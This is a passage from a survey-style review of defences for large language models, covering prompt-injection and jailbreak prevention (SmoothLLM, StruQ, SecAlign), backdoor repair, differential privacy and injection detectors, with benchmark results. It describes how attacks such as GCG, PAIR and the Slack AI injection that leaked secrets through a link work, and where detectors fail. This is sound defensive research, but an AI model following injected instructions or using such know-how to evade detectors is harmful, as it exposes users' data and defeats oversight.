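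*Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines prevention more broadly, as processing a model's inputs, outputs or internals to reduce the effect of an attack. It defines detection as monitoring inputs and outputs and responding to malicious behaviour. This definition of prevention covers retrained models, but it overlaps with detection, since a filter that deletes a harmful sentence from an answer fits both. The survey's introduction cites a paper by Jain and colleagues as an example of prevention, but a table lists the same paper under detection. Neither label fits the whole paper, which is a source for both paraphrasing and perplexity filters.

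*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) offers the most usable test of a preventive defence. Even under attack, the defended model must answer the legitimate instruction as well as an undefended model would. Anyone can check this from the response the user receives.

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), a defence against jailbreaking, is harder to classify. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and collects the model's response to every copy. A judge, which may be a simple text check or another model, decides whether each response is a jailbreak, and the software returns one of the responses that match the majority verdict. Both surveys class SmoothLLM as prevention, although its judge acts as a detector and Robey and colleagues write of detecting adversarial inputs.

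The surveys' choice is defensible because SmoothLLM never blocks anything. It always returns one of the model's responses, even a harmful one if most are harmful. The distinction between prevention and detection also matters less for jailbreaks than for prompt injection. The right response to a forbidden request is a refusal, so the user sees much the same thing whether the model refuses or a filter blocks the exchange.

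### Changing what the model reads

The defences that are easiest to apply change the model's input without changing the model. In paraphrasing, a model first rewrites the untrusted data, and the application uses the rewritten version for the real task. An attack that depends on an exact string of odd tokens is unlikely to survive this. An injected instruction in plain English is more likely to survive, because a good paraphrase preserves meaning. The model that does the rewriting also has to read the hostile text, so it could itself follow the instruction.

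Retokenisation changes how the software splits text into tokens. A common tokeniser starts from small pieces and merges pairs that often occur together. BPE-dropout skips some of these merges at random, so the model receives the same words in more and smaller pieces, though common words mostly stay whole. Liu and colleagues attribute its weak results to dropping tokens at random, which often misses the injected ones. However, they earlier describe it as dropping merges, which would leave the injected instruction complete and perhaps still readable to the model.

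Other defences try to make the model treat data as data:

- Delimiters enclose the data in quotation marks, XML tags or a random sequence of characters. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal put spotlighting, which makes the data stand out from the instructions, in this group.
- Sandwich prevention repeats the real task after the data, in case something in the data has led the model away from it.
- Instructional prevention adds a warning to the original instruction, telling the model to ignore any other instructions it finds.

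A related defence against jailbreaks, the self-reminder, wraps the user's message in text that tells the model to act responsibly. Liao and colleagues report that it cut the success rate of jailbreaks against ChatGPT from 67.21% to 19.34% on one dataset. They also describe Signed-Prompt, which replaces permitted commands with character sequences that rarely occur in ordinary language, so that the application can ignore any command without this "signature". This suits an application with a short list of commands, but is much harder to apply to an assistant that has to accept any request.

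All of these methods except Signed-Prompt's final check rely on the model to interpret the markers and reminders as the developer intended.

### Testing the prompt defences

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how well such methods work, using seven ordinary language tasks: finding duplicate sentences, correcting grammar, detecting hate speech, judging whether one sentence follows from another, judging sentiment, detecting spam, and summarising. Each task served both as the user's task and as the attacker's, which gives 49 combinations, and they sampled 100 pairs of examples for each. They tested five attacks on ten models, then five preventive and five detection-based defences against the strongest attack, which combines the techniques of the others. The preventive defences all ran on GPT-4.

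The benchmark scores an attack in two ways. The attack success value is the model's score on the attacker's task when that task is hidden in the user's data. The matching rate compares the model's output under attack with its output when asked directly to do the attacker's task. When the attacker wanted a summary, the success value was only about 0.4, but GPT-4 scored 0.41 on the same summaries when asked directly. The matching rate of about 0.8 shows that the attack worked well and that the success value was low because the summaries didn't score highly even without an attack.

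A third measure is the model's performance on the user's task with no attack present, which shows how much a defence degrades normal use. The table averages the published results over the seven user tasks.

| Defence (GPT-4) | Attack success value | Matching rate | Change in performance without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.87 | |
| Paraphrasing | 0.21 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Retokenisation | 0.41 | 0.49 | −0.06 |
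| Delimiters | 0.48 | 0.56 | −0.08 |
| Sandwich prevention | 0.46 | 0.52 | −0.01 |
| Instructional prevention | 0.38 | 0.47 | less than −0.01 |

Two of the losses given here differ from the summary in Liu and colleagues' paper, which reports an average loss of 0.06 for sandwich prevention and 0.02 for instructional prevention. Those figures are totals over the seven tasks, so the average losses are smaller than reported. The correction does not change how effective either defence is.

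Paraphrasing stopped the most attacks but also reduced ordinary performance the most. GPT-4's score on grammar correction fell from 0.48 to 0.01, which is unsurprising, since a paraphrased sentence no longer contains the errors the user wanted corrected. Its score on hate speech fell from 0.79 to 0.50. For finding duplicate sentences, however, paraphrasing cut the attack success value from 0.76 to 0.06 and slightly improved ordinary performance. A developer who needs only that task would have good reason to use paraphrasing, despite its average performance loss across tasks.

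Some of the other averages also conceal large differences between tasks. Instructional prevention reduced the success value to 0.13 when the user's task was detecting hate speech, but only from 0.75 to 0.73 when it was summarising. Both kinds of added instruction improved hate speech detection but made summaries worse. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model summarised the extra instructions along with the text. Retokenisation reduced the score on spam detection from 0.92 to 0.71, which is hard to reconcile with Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal's claim that it does not significantly degrade a model's behaviour on harmless prompts.

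Liu and colleagues conclude that no preventive defence in the benchmark is sufficient. Their attacks used fixed templates and did not adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better. However, GPT-4 in 2023 had little of the training against prompt injection that newer models receive. The absolute rates are therefore a poor guide to current products, but it is still good practice to report security and usefulness together, as the benchmark does.

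### How much does a vote help?

SmoothLLM defends against jailbreaks such as GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which use a model's gradients to find a string of characters that makes the model comply with a forbidden request when added to the prompt. Robey and colleagues found that changing about 10% of the characters often stops these strings from working. SmoothLLM therefore alters several copies of the prompt, because a single altered copy may still get through.

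Let $\alpha$ be the chance that one altered copy defeats the attack. If the $N$ copies are independent, the chance that the vote defeats it is

$$P = \sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t} \alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

where $t$ is the number of copies that defeat the attack. With five copies and $\alpha = 0.8$, at least three must succeed:

$$P = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 \approx 0.94$$

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five copies defeat the attack. Voting raises the defence's success rate from 80% to 94%, but lowers it when $\alpha$ is below one half. At $\alpha = 0.4$, five copies would succeed 32% of the time.

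The calculation assumes that the same $\alpha$ applies to every attack. The software draws the random changes to each prompt independently, but some attack prompts break more easily than others. Suppose that 80% of attacks fail on every altered copy and the other 20% succeed on every copy. A random copy of a random attack would still fail 80% of the time, but the vote would stop only 80% of attacks, no matter how many copies it used. Real attacks lie somewhere between this case and a uniform $\alpha$.

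The published results fit this concern. SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and about 50% on Llama 2, both open models, to below 1% on each when it used more than six copies of the prompt with swapped characters. PAIR, an attack in which one language model writes persuasive prompts for another, depends more on meaning than on exact characters. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29.

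Robey and colleagues also derived a formal guarantee, but it requires an attack to fail whenever at least $k$ characters of its added string have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna with 7 billion parameters. The attacks faded gradually instead of failing at a fixed point. For GCG on Llama 2 with swapped characters, they fitted the success rate as

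$$\text{ASR}(k) \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$$

The last term means that about 1.3% of attacks would succeed no matter how many changes were made. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore replace the original condition with a weaker one that allows an attack to succeed with probability up to $\varepsilon$ after $k$ changes. In their example, an organisation that accepts $\varepsilon = 0.05$ needs $k = 6$ and about ten copies for a 95% guarantee.

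That guarantee is more believable than the original, but it depends on a curve fitted to known attacks, which new attacks may not follow. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that the changes may not act independently on attacks that exploit the structure of language. They also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence. Robey and colleagues tested an adaptive version of GCG and found it no stronger than the ordinary one, which gives some reassurance about GCG but not about other attacks.

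SmoothLLM needs no retraining, but every copy requires another query. Even two copies can help, because the rule treats a tie as a failed attack. With 10% of characters swapped, two copies reduced GCG's success on Llama 2 from 52% to 3.1%. Changing characters also makes harmless questions harder to read. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, 20 copies with 5% of characters changed reduced Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%.

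To avoid this loss, Robey and colleagues tried having the model answer the original prompt whenever the vote found no jailbreak. Taken literally, this rule would return the jailbroken answer exactly when altering the copies had defeated the attack. They report that the variant was about as robust as the standard version, so their description probably leaves out a step.

### Training a model to keep instructions and data apart

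A developer who controls the model can go further than markers and reminders. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) bases its defence on the parameterised queries that solved SQL injection. The application sends the instruction and the data separately, and ordinary software called the front end joins them with special reserved tokens. The front end removes any imitation of these tokens from the data. It repeats the removal until nothing changes, because deleting one forbidden string can create another from the text on either side.

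The front end prevents an attacker from forging the boundary, but the model must still ignore instructions that appear in the data. Chen, Piet and colleagues therefore fine-tuned base models on a mixture of examples. About half were ordinary, and the rest had an additional instruction planted in the data. In half of these altered examples, the planted instruction followed a fake answer to the first instruction. The correct response always answered only the instruction given outside the data.

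The defence reduced the success rate of all hand-written attacks to 2% or less on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Mistral. Usefulness hardly changed. Llama scored 67.6% with the defence and 67.2% without it, while Mistral scored 78.7% with it and 80.0% without it. The defence was much less effective against attacks that search for a successful wording, such as GCG, whose success rate on Llama fell only from 97% to 58%. The attacker in that test could see the model's gradients, which is more access than most real attackers have, but the result shows that the model had not learned a dependable rule.

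SecAlign changes what the model learns from. For a classifier with two possible answers, making the right answer more likely makes the wrong one less likely. A language model has countless possible answers, so it can become better at the right response without becoming much less likely to follow an injected instruction. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore show the model two responses to the same compromised input $x$: a desirable one, $y_w$, which answers the user, and an undesirable one, $y_l$, which answers the attacker. For any response $y$, let

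$$r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ those of the original. So $r(y)$ is positive if training has made the response more likely. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training responds to differences from the original model. The loss falls when the desirable response gains probability relative to the undesirable one. Software can build these examples from an ordinary dataset, so nobody has to label them.

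On five models, SecAlign reduced the success rate of fixed, hand-written attacks to 0% and of most optimised attacks to below 10%, at most a quarter of the rate with StruQ. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that it generalises to "unknown and yet-to-come attacks". The tested attacks were new to the model, which supports the claim about unknown attacks, but nobody can test a defence against attacks that don't exist yet.

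They also reported little loss of usefulness, but that result did not hold up in larger tests. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, which shares several authors with the first paper, found that SecAlign badly damaged a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's work as an agent. In training, SecAlign had always placed the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent's input, that is often the user's real request. In one example, the defended model returned nothing.

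The revised method puts the planted instruction sometimes at the beginning and sometimes at the end. It also uses example responses that the model itself generated before defensive training, so the model doesn't have to learn another writer's style at the same time. The table compares versions of Llama 3.3 70B on two tests of prompt injection: AgentDojo, in which agents use tools, and SEP.

| Training | AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | SEP attacks that succeeded |
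|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 14.7% | 99.7% |
| Instruction always at the end, model's own responses | 15.5% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Varied position, responses from an older model | 15.5% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Varied position, responses from GPT-5 | 57.7% | 7.7% | 36.2% |
| Varied position, model's own responses | 84.5% | 1.9% | 4.0% |

The two versions with a perfect security score on AgentDojo completed fewer than one task in six. The final version looks far better, but it also completed many more tasks than the undefended model, which is odd for a defence. Part of that gain may come from the extra training teaching the model to use the test's tools properly, not from security. On a web-browsing test, task completion fell slightly, from 62.2% to 59.5%, which is more usual for a defence. Fully successful attacks fell from an already low 2.4% to 0%.

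*DefenseComposer* (2026), a later study of defences against indirect injection, shows more plainly why a 0% attack success rate can mislead. In its tests, an undefended Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a rate of 0%, but it also completed just 2 of 40 harmless tasks. In one case it failed because it wrote a plan in prose where the software required a structured command. An agent that can't call its tools can't carry out an attack that needs them. The version trained with Meta-SecAlign completed no more harmless tasks than the undefended model, so the 0% on that set-up doesn't show whether the training works.

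This kind of training also depends on the application labelling its inputs correctly. If a developer puts a retrieved web page in the user's part of the prompt, the model will treat the page as the user's own words. The training also offers little protection against jailbreaks, because Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues assume that the user is trustworthy.

### Repairing weights and masking embeddings

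Backdoors need a different defence because the fault is already in the model. The oldest remedy is to fine-tune the model on clean data, in the hope that the new training overwrites the hidden behaviour. Fine-mixing first blends the suspect weights with those of the original pre-trained model, then fine-tunes the blend on a small clean dataset. Fine-mixing requires an untampered original, so it can't help if the backdoor entered during pre-training. The experiments by Hu and colleagues described earlier show that such a backdoor can survive a full course of later training on clean data.

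Embedding purification aims at triggers that are unusual words. Inside a model, each word has an embedding, and fine-tuning moves the embeddings of common words further than those of rare ones, because the common words turn up more often. A trigger word breaks this pattern, since it is rare in normal text but has moved a long way. The method gives each word $i$ a score:

$$s_i = \frac{\|E_i^{\text{suspect}} - E_i^{\text{original}}\|}{\log(\max(f_i, 20))}$$

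The numerator is the distance that the word's embedding has moved, and $f_i$ is the word's frequency in a large clean collection of text. The floor of 20 stops extremely rare words from getting huge scores just because the denominator is tiny. The software then resets the highest-scoring words, for instance the top 200, to their original embeddings. The method detects suspicious words, but it counts as prevention because it repairs the model so that it can keep working. It would probably miss a trigger made of a topic or a combination of common words, because no single embedding would have to move unusually far.

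Dimensional masking protects stored embeddings of whole texts from inversion. The service overwrites the first number in each embedding with a code for the text's language. This disrupts programs trained to turn unmasked embeddings back into words. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal report that search works as well as before. But the hundreds of other numbers are unchanged and carry nearly all the information. An attacker who can obtain masked embeddings for known texts could train a new program on those, so the method looks more like an obstacle to existing attacks than lasting protection.

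### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of a computation. Let $A$ be a randomised training algorithm, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. The algorithm is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

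A small $\varepsilon$ means the finished model would look much the same with or without the record. The term $\delta$ allows for a chance that this protection fails, so $\delta$ should be tiny.

The standard way to train a neural network under this definition is DP-SGD, differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training averages the gradients from a batch of examples. DP-SGD first shrinks any example's gradient that exceeds a chosen length $C$, then adds random noise to the total:

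$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

Here $B$ is the number of examples in the batch, $g_i$ is the gradient from example $i$, and $\mathcal{N}$ is noise whose size depends on $\sigma$. The cap limits how much any one example can change the model, and the noise hides the influence that remains. Each step causes some privacy loss, and the developer adds up the losses over the whole run to get the final $\varepsilon$.

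The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let $S$ be all the models for which an attacker would say that a particular record was in the training data. If the record was there, the probability of that verdict is the attack's true positive rate (TPR). If it wasn't, the probability is the false positive rate (FPR). So

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta$$

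With $\varepsilon = 1$, a negligible $\delta$ and a false positive rate of 1%, no attack can identify more than about 2.7% of members, whatever its method or computing power. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the same formula gives 2,981%, which is above 100% and so sets no limit. Applying the definition to the records that the attacker calls non-members gives a limit of 99.97%, which is barely more useful. A model trained at $\varepsilon = 8$ may still resist every known attack, but the evidence for its privacy is then the failure of those attacks rather than the mathematical guarantee.

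Even a strong differential privacy guarantee limits only what the presence of a record adds. This is less than Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal suggest when they write that nobody can deduce sensitive information about individual records. A model that learns from thousands of other patients that a symptom usually means a certain disease can apply this to someone whose record it never saw. The guarantee also weakens for a person who appears in several records. A guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ for one record becomes $\varepsilon = 10$ for ten records together.

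The same survey describes differential privacy as much less effective against gradient leakage. One reason is that if a central server adds the noise after collecting everyone's gradients, the finished model is private, but the server's operator has already seen the gradients without noise. To protect themselves from the operator, hospitals would each have to add noise before sending their gradients.

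Noise harms a single hospital's update far more than it harms central training, because it is large compared with one hospital's contribution. In DP-SGD, the noise in the average shrinks in proportion to the batch size, so an update based on 8 letters would need noise 1,000 times larger, relative to the average gradient, than a central batch of 8,000 letters. With less noise, the update remains useful but may still reveal text. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal note that attackers can exploit patterns across gradients that modest noise does not hide.

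Central training also has drawbacks. Larger batches dilute the noise but require more computation, and the cap on gradients removes some of what the model could have learned from unusual examples. Google trained its 2025 model VaultGemma, which has 1 billion parameters, from scratch with an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 and a tiny $\delta$. It found the model about as capable as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. At that $\varepsilon$ and a 1% false positive rate, an attacker could identify at most 7.4% of members. The guarantee applies to single sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a fact that appears in many documents gets less protection.

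A company with a small set of medical records could find this trade-off worthwhile, especially because fine-tuning data is easier to attack than pre-training data. The trade-off is harder to justify for a general model trained once on trillions of tokens of public text, where the membership attacks described earlier barely do better than guessing.

### Limiting what the application can do

All the defences against injection described so far try to stop the model from being fooled. An application can also limit what a fooled model can do. Ordinary software outside the model decides which tools the model may call, which files it may open and which actions need a person's approval. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues consider such restrictions complementary to their training, and David C's advice to treat every connected tool as if the attacker controlled it supports similar restrictions.

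Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues recount an attack on Slack AI that shows what a policy could add. Slack AI searched a company's messages to answer questions. An attacker posted an instruction in a public channel, and when another employee asked about something confidential, the assistant retrieved both the confidential message and the attacker's post. It then followed the instruction and produced a link with the secret encoded in it. Clicking the link would send the secret to the attacker.

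A defended model might have ignored the instruction. An application that removed links to unknown websites would have blocked this route even if the model had obeyed. The application could also have refused to combine private messages with posts from people who had no access to them. These rules don't depend on how persuasive the attacker's wording is, because the code that enforces them doesn't interpret it.

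The rules have drawbacks. Employees sometimes want links to outside websites, and an assistant that asks permission for every action saves little work and may train people to approve without reading. Policies also don't stop attacks whose goal is a false answer. If a poisoned document makes an assistant give an employee the wrong bank details, the assistant breaks no policy, because every policy has to let it write text.

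## How do detection-based defences work?

A detector can inspect a model's input, output or training data. Its false negative rate is the share of attacks it misses, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Both rates are needed to judge a detector, because it could miss no attacks by flagging everything or raise no false alarms by flagging nothing.

### Perplexity

For a text of $t$ tokens, the definition of perplexity that Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal give is equivalent to

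$$\text{PPL} = (p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_t)^{-1/t}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to token $i$ after reading the ones before it. The logarithm of the perplexity is the loss that membership inference uses. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.25. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is $0.01^{-1/4} \approx 3.2$. If odd tokens with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001 take the place of the last two, the product falls to $10^{-8}$ and the perplexity rises to 100. The detector flags any text above a chosen threshold. It suits attacks like GCG, whose computer-generated strings look like nonsense.

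A short odd passage has little effect on the perplexity of a long text. If 90 tokens in a 100-token text each have a probability of 0.1 and the other ten each have a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity of the whole text is about 20, compared with 10 without the odd passage. Windowed perplexity scores each stretch of text separately, so a window containing just those ten tokens would score 10,000.

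Neither version helps much against an attack written by a person in ordinary English, because such an attack is about as predictable as the harmless text around it. A threshold low enough to catch it would also flag much harmless text. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal report that a classifier using both perplexity and length does much better than perplexity alone, but add that human-written attacks also tend to be of normal length.

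### Asking a model

An application can ask a language model whether a text contains an attack. The answer depends on the model's judgement, and a cautious model may flag nearly every text.

Known-answer detection tests how a model responds to suspect text instead of asking for its opinion of the text. The software gives the model a random code, tells it to repeat the code and ignore the text that follows, and then adds the suspect text. If the code is missing from the reply, the model has probably followed an instruction in the text instead, so the software flags the text.

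Liu and colleagues tested both these methods and the preventive defences against the same combined attack in their 2023 benchmark. They also ran each detector on 100 clean texts for each of the user's seven tasks. Each cell below gives the share of attacks missed, then the share of clean texts flagged. The response check is applied to the model's answer instead of the input.

| User's task | Perplexity | Windowed perplexity | Asking the model | Response check | Known answer |
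|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate sentences | 77% / 2% | 40% / 4% | 0% / 21% | 16% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Grammar correction | 100% / 0% | 99% / 0% | 0% / 23% | 100% / 0% | 12% / 0% |
| Hate speech | 100% / 1% | 99% / 2% | 0% / 93% | 15% / 13% | 3% / 7% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 83% / 1% | 57% / 1% | 0% / 16% | 16% / 0% | 2% / 0% |
| Sentiment | 100% / 3% | 94% / 3% | 0% / 15% | 16% / 3% | 1% / 0% |
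| Spam | 100% / 2% | 99% / 2% | 0% / 83% | 17% / 6% | 5% / 0% |
| Summarising | 97% / 2% | 75% / 2% | 0% / 38% | 100% / 0% | 3% / 0% |

Perplexity detection missed about 94% of the attacks on average, as expected for attacks written in fluent English. Liu and colleagues had set the thresholds for both perplexity methods to flag at most 1% of a separate sample of clean texts. On the clean test texts, plain perplexity still flagged up to 3% and windowed perplexity up to 4%, so the false-positive rate can exceed its target even when the threshold is chosen carefully. GPT-4, when asked to judge the texts, caught every attack but also flagged 93% of the clean texts in the hate speech task.

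Known-answer detection did best, but it was less reliable against simpler attacks. When the user's task was grammar correction and the attacker's was sentiment analysis, it missed between 53% and 86% of the texts from three of the four simpler attacks. Most of the missed texts succeeded against the application. A model can ignore an injected instruction during the detection test, which asks it to repeat a code, and still follow that instruction when correcting grammar.

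How well known-answer detection works also depends on which model is asked to repeat the code. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on six open models. Its AUC was about 0.98 on Gemma 2 2B and Mistral Nemo, but exactly 0.5, no better than guessing, on three Qwen3 models, which repeated the code with or without an injection. Qin and colleagues conclude that the method measures a model's susceptibility to injection, not whether an injection is present. If so, it will work less well as ordinary models become more resistant.

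### Training a model to be fooled

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, get around this problem by training a separate detection model to be unusually easy to hijack. Let $h$ be that model's loss on a text, which grows as its reply gets further from the code. Training minimises

$$\beta\,\bar{h}_{\text{clean}} - \bar{h}_{\text{contaminated}}$$

where the bars denote averages over a set of clean texts and a set of contaminated ones, and $\beta$ is the weight given to avoiding false alarms. The first term rewards the model for repeating the code when the text is clean, and the second for losing it when an injection is present. Training alternates between searching for contaminated texts that the current detector misses and retraining the detector on them. Three rounds were enough.

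The test set had 35,700 contaminated texts, made with nine attacks on the same seven tasks, and 700 clean texts. DataSentinel missed at most 7% of the contaminated texts in any combination of attack and task, and usually none. It flagged one clean text. Ordinary known-answer detection, run on the same small model, flagged 1% to 10% of the clean texts, depending on the task, and missed up to 21% of the texts made with one optimised attack. Prompt Guard, a classifier from Meta, caught all the texts made with that attack but flagged 60% to 100% of the clean texts. A DataSentinel check took 1.6 seconds, while the application's own model took 15.3 seconds to do its task. Training DataSentinel cost about $0.90 in rented computing.

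DataSentinel's near-zero false positive rate was measured on clean texts such as text messages, film reviews and news sentences, few of which would contain instructions, so the rate may be higher on texts that do. Liu and colleagues accept that the detector may flag a harmless instruction, which would be a serious drawback for an assistant that reads work emails. It also missed 87% of one set of attacks in which the user and the attacker both wanted sentiment analysis, because an attacker with the same task as the user may not need to inject an instruction.

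### Trained classifiers

Most detectors that developers can download are small classifiers trained on examples of harmless and malicious text. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Zhuowen Liu (2026) tested fifteen of them on the text an agent reads, mostly tool output. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench (a simulation of customer service), without running a language model, so the original outputs were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted known injections and replayed the calls again. A third benchmark, BIPIA, uses emails, tables and code.

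The table shows five of the fifteen detectors. The first two columns of figures give results on harmless AgentDojo outputs at each detector's default threshold, and a task counts as stopped if the detector flags any output in it. The last three columns give the share of injections caught when the threshold allows 1% false positives.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks stopped | Caught: AgentDojo | Caught: τ-bench | Caught: BIPIA |
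|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard classified a message confirming a password change as an attack with complete confidence. It scored highest on BIPIA because its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. That data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. This did not help, as PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those instructions and 55.8% of the outputs containing unfamiliar ones. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training data, whether or not that data included the attack. A company choosing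 a detector should therefore test it on outputs from the company's own tools.

The chance of a false alarm also grows as an agent reads more outputs during a task. If a detector has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each output, an agent that reads 20 outputs has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

*PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports a similar problem with harmless inputs chosen to be difficult. For the fine-tuned detectors it covers, no threshold kept false positives on these inputs at or below 10% while maintaining strong overall detection. About a third of the wrongly blocked inputs scored above 0.9, so moving the threshold could not correct those errors. *PIDS-Bench* attributes the problem to training specifically on injections. The Horizon-Labs result suggests that such training can avoid the problem if its examples look like real tool outputs.

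A newer detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, learns from matched pairs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, collected injections that a deployed browser agent had met on real websites, rewrote the surrounding pages to protect privacy, and made a clean copy of each page without the injection. Training adds a penalty that shrinks as the attacked page, $x^+$, scores further above its clean copy, $x^-$:

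$$\lambda \log\left(1 + e^{\,m - f(x^+) + f(x^-)}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the detector's score, $m$ is the desired gap, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The two pages share a topic and layout, so the detector cannot use either to distinguish them.

The test set had 9,175 pairs. When BrowseSafe-Guard read the pages' HTML, it flagged 1.35% of the clean pages, and its accuracy of 98.3% implies that it missed about 2% of the attacks. GPT-6 Astra, simply asked to judge the same pages, missed about 3.5% of the attacks but flagged 14.3% of the clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4.0% of the clean pages but missed about a fifth of the attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard's false positive rate rose to 7.4% when the pages were converted to plain formatted text.

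The comparison favours BrowseSafe-Guard because it was trained on other pages from the same collection. Chen and colleagues also had three large models judge each real page twice, and kept the page only if the models identified an injection in at least four of the six judgements. The collection therefore leaves out some of the hardest attacks, which most of those models overlook.

### Checking the answer

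A detector can also check the model's answer. The simplest check is whether the answer has the right form. A spam filter should reply "spam" or "not spam", so a poem suggests an attack. In the 2023 benchmark, this check missed 15% to 17% of attacks on tasks with a fixed set of answers. Most of these misses are explained by the one in seven combinations for each task (14%) where the attacker's task was of the same type as the user's, so any valid label would have looked right. For grammar correction and summarising, where almost any text could be a valid answer, the check missed every attack.

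Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe several ways to judge the content of an answer. In backtranslation, a model infers a request that could have produced the answer, and the software rejects the original prompt if the model refuses the inferred request. The inferred request tends to be explicit about anything the original prompt disguised. Another method asks the model to repeat its own answer and treats a poor match between the answer and the repetition as a sign of harmful content. Safety classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard read the prompt and response together and label them safe or unsafe.

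A safety classifier is better suited to jailbreaks than to prompt injection because it detects harmful content. If an injected instruction makes an assistant list five garden birds or give the wrong bank details for a supplier, the answer does not look harmful. Checking only the final answer is also too late if an agent has already sent an email, so the software would have to check each proposed action before carrying it out.

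### Poisoned data and triggered inputs

Anomaly detection searches a training set for poisoned examples before the model learns from them. Perplexity can pick out examples that aren't fluent English. Embeddings can reveal a group of examples with suspiciously similar meanings, even if they share no words with the trigger. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal also mention stopping training early, which limits the effect of poisoned examples but reduces accuracy somewhat. They consider removing the poisoned examples much more effective.

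False alarms do less harm when a filter screens training data than when it screens a live service. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in the largest model, which was trained on text equivalent to about 155 million documents. A filter that wrongly removed 1% of the harmless documents would discard about 1.5 million of them, but no user would see a refusal, and the developer would still have 99% of the data. However, the filter would have to find nearly all the poisoned documents, and fluent ones are as hard to detect by perplexity as fluent injections.

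If the model already has a backdoor, a detector can look for inputs that contain the trigger. Robustness-aware perturbation adds a rare word to the input and treats the input as suspicious if the probability of the model's answer drops unusually little. For a clean film review, the probability of "positive" might fall from 0.90 to 0.70. If the review contains a trigger, the probability might fall only from 0.99 to 0.98, because attackers design triggers to work in many contexts.

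Masking-differential prompting looks for the opposite sign, an unusually large change. It hides random words and measures how far the model's internal representation of the text moves:

$$\tau(X) = \Delta\big(d(X), d(\hat{X})\big)$$

where $\hat{X}$ is the masked text, $d$ gives its representation relative to a few known examples, and $\Delta$ is the distance between the two. The methods don't contradict each other. Adding a word leaves the trigger in place, whereas masking may hide it and so switch the backdoor off.

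Both methods suit classifiers better than chatbots. Robustness-aware perturbation needs the probability of one particular label, and a chatbot's written reply has no such label. A trigger that is a topic or a long template might also still work after a few words are hidden.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks. A detector that misses 10% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests would catch 90 attacks. It would also flag 1% of the other 999,900 requests, which makes 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

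$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

The detector classifies 99% of requests correctly, but more than 99% of its alarms are false because attacks are rare. For half the alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 11,000. Tests with a few hundred clean texts cannot measure a rate that low. DataSentinel's single false alarm in 700 would mean about 1,400 in a million requests.

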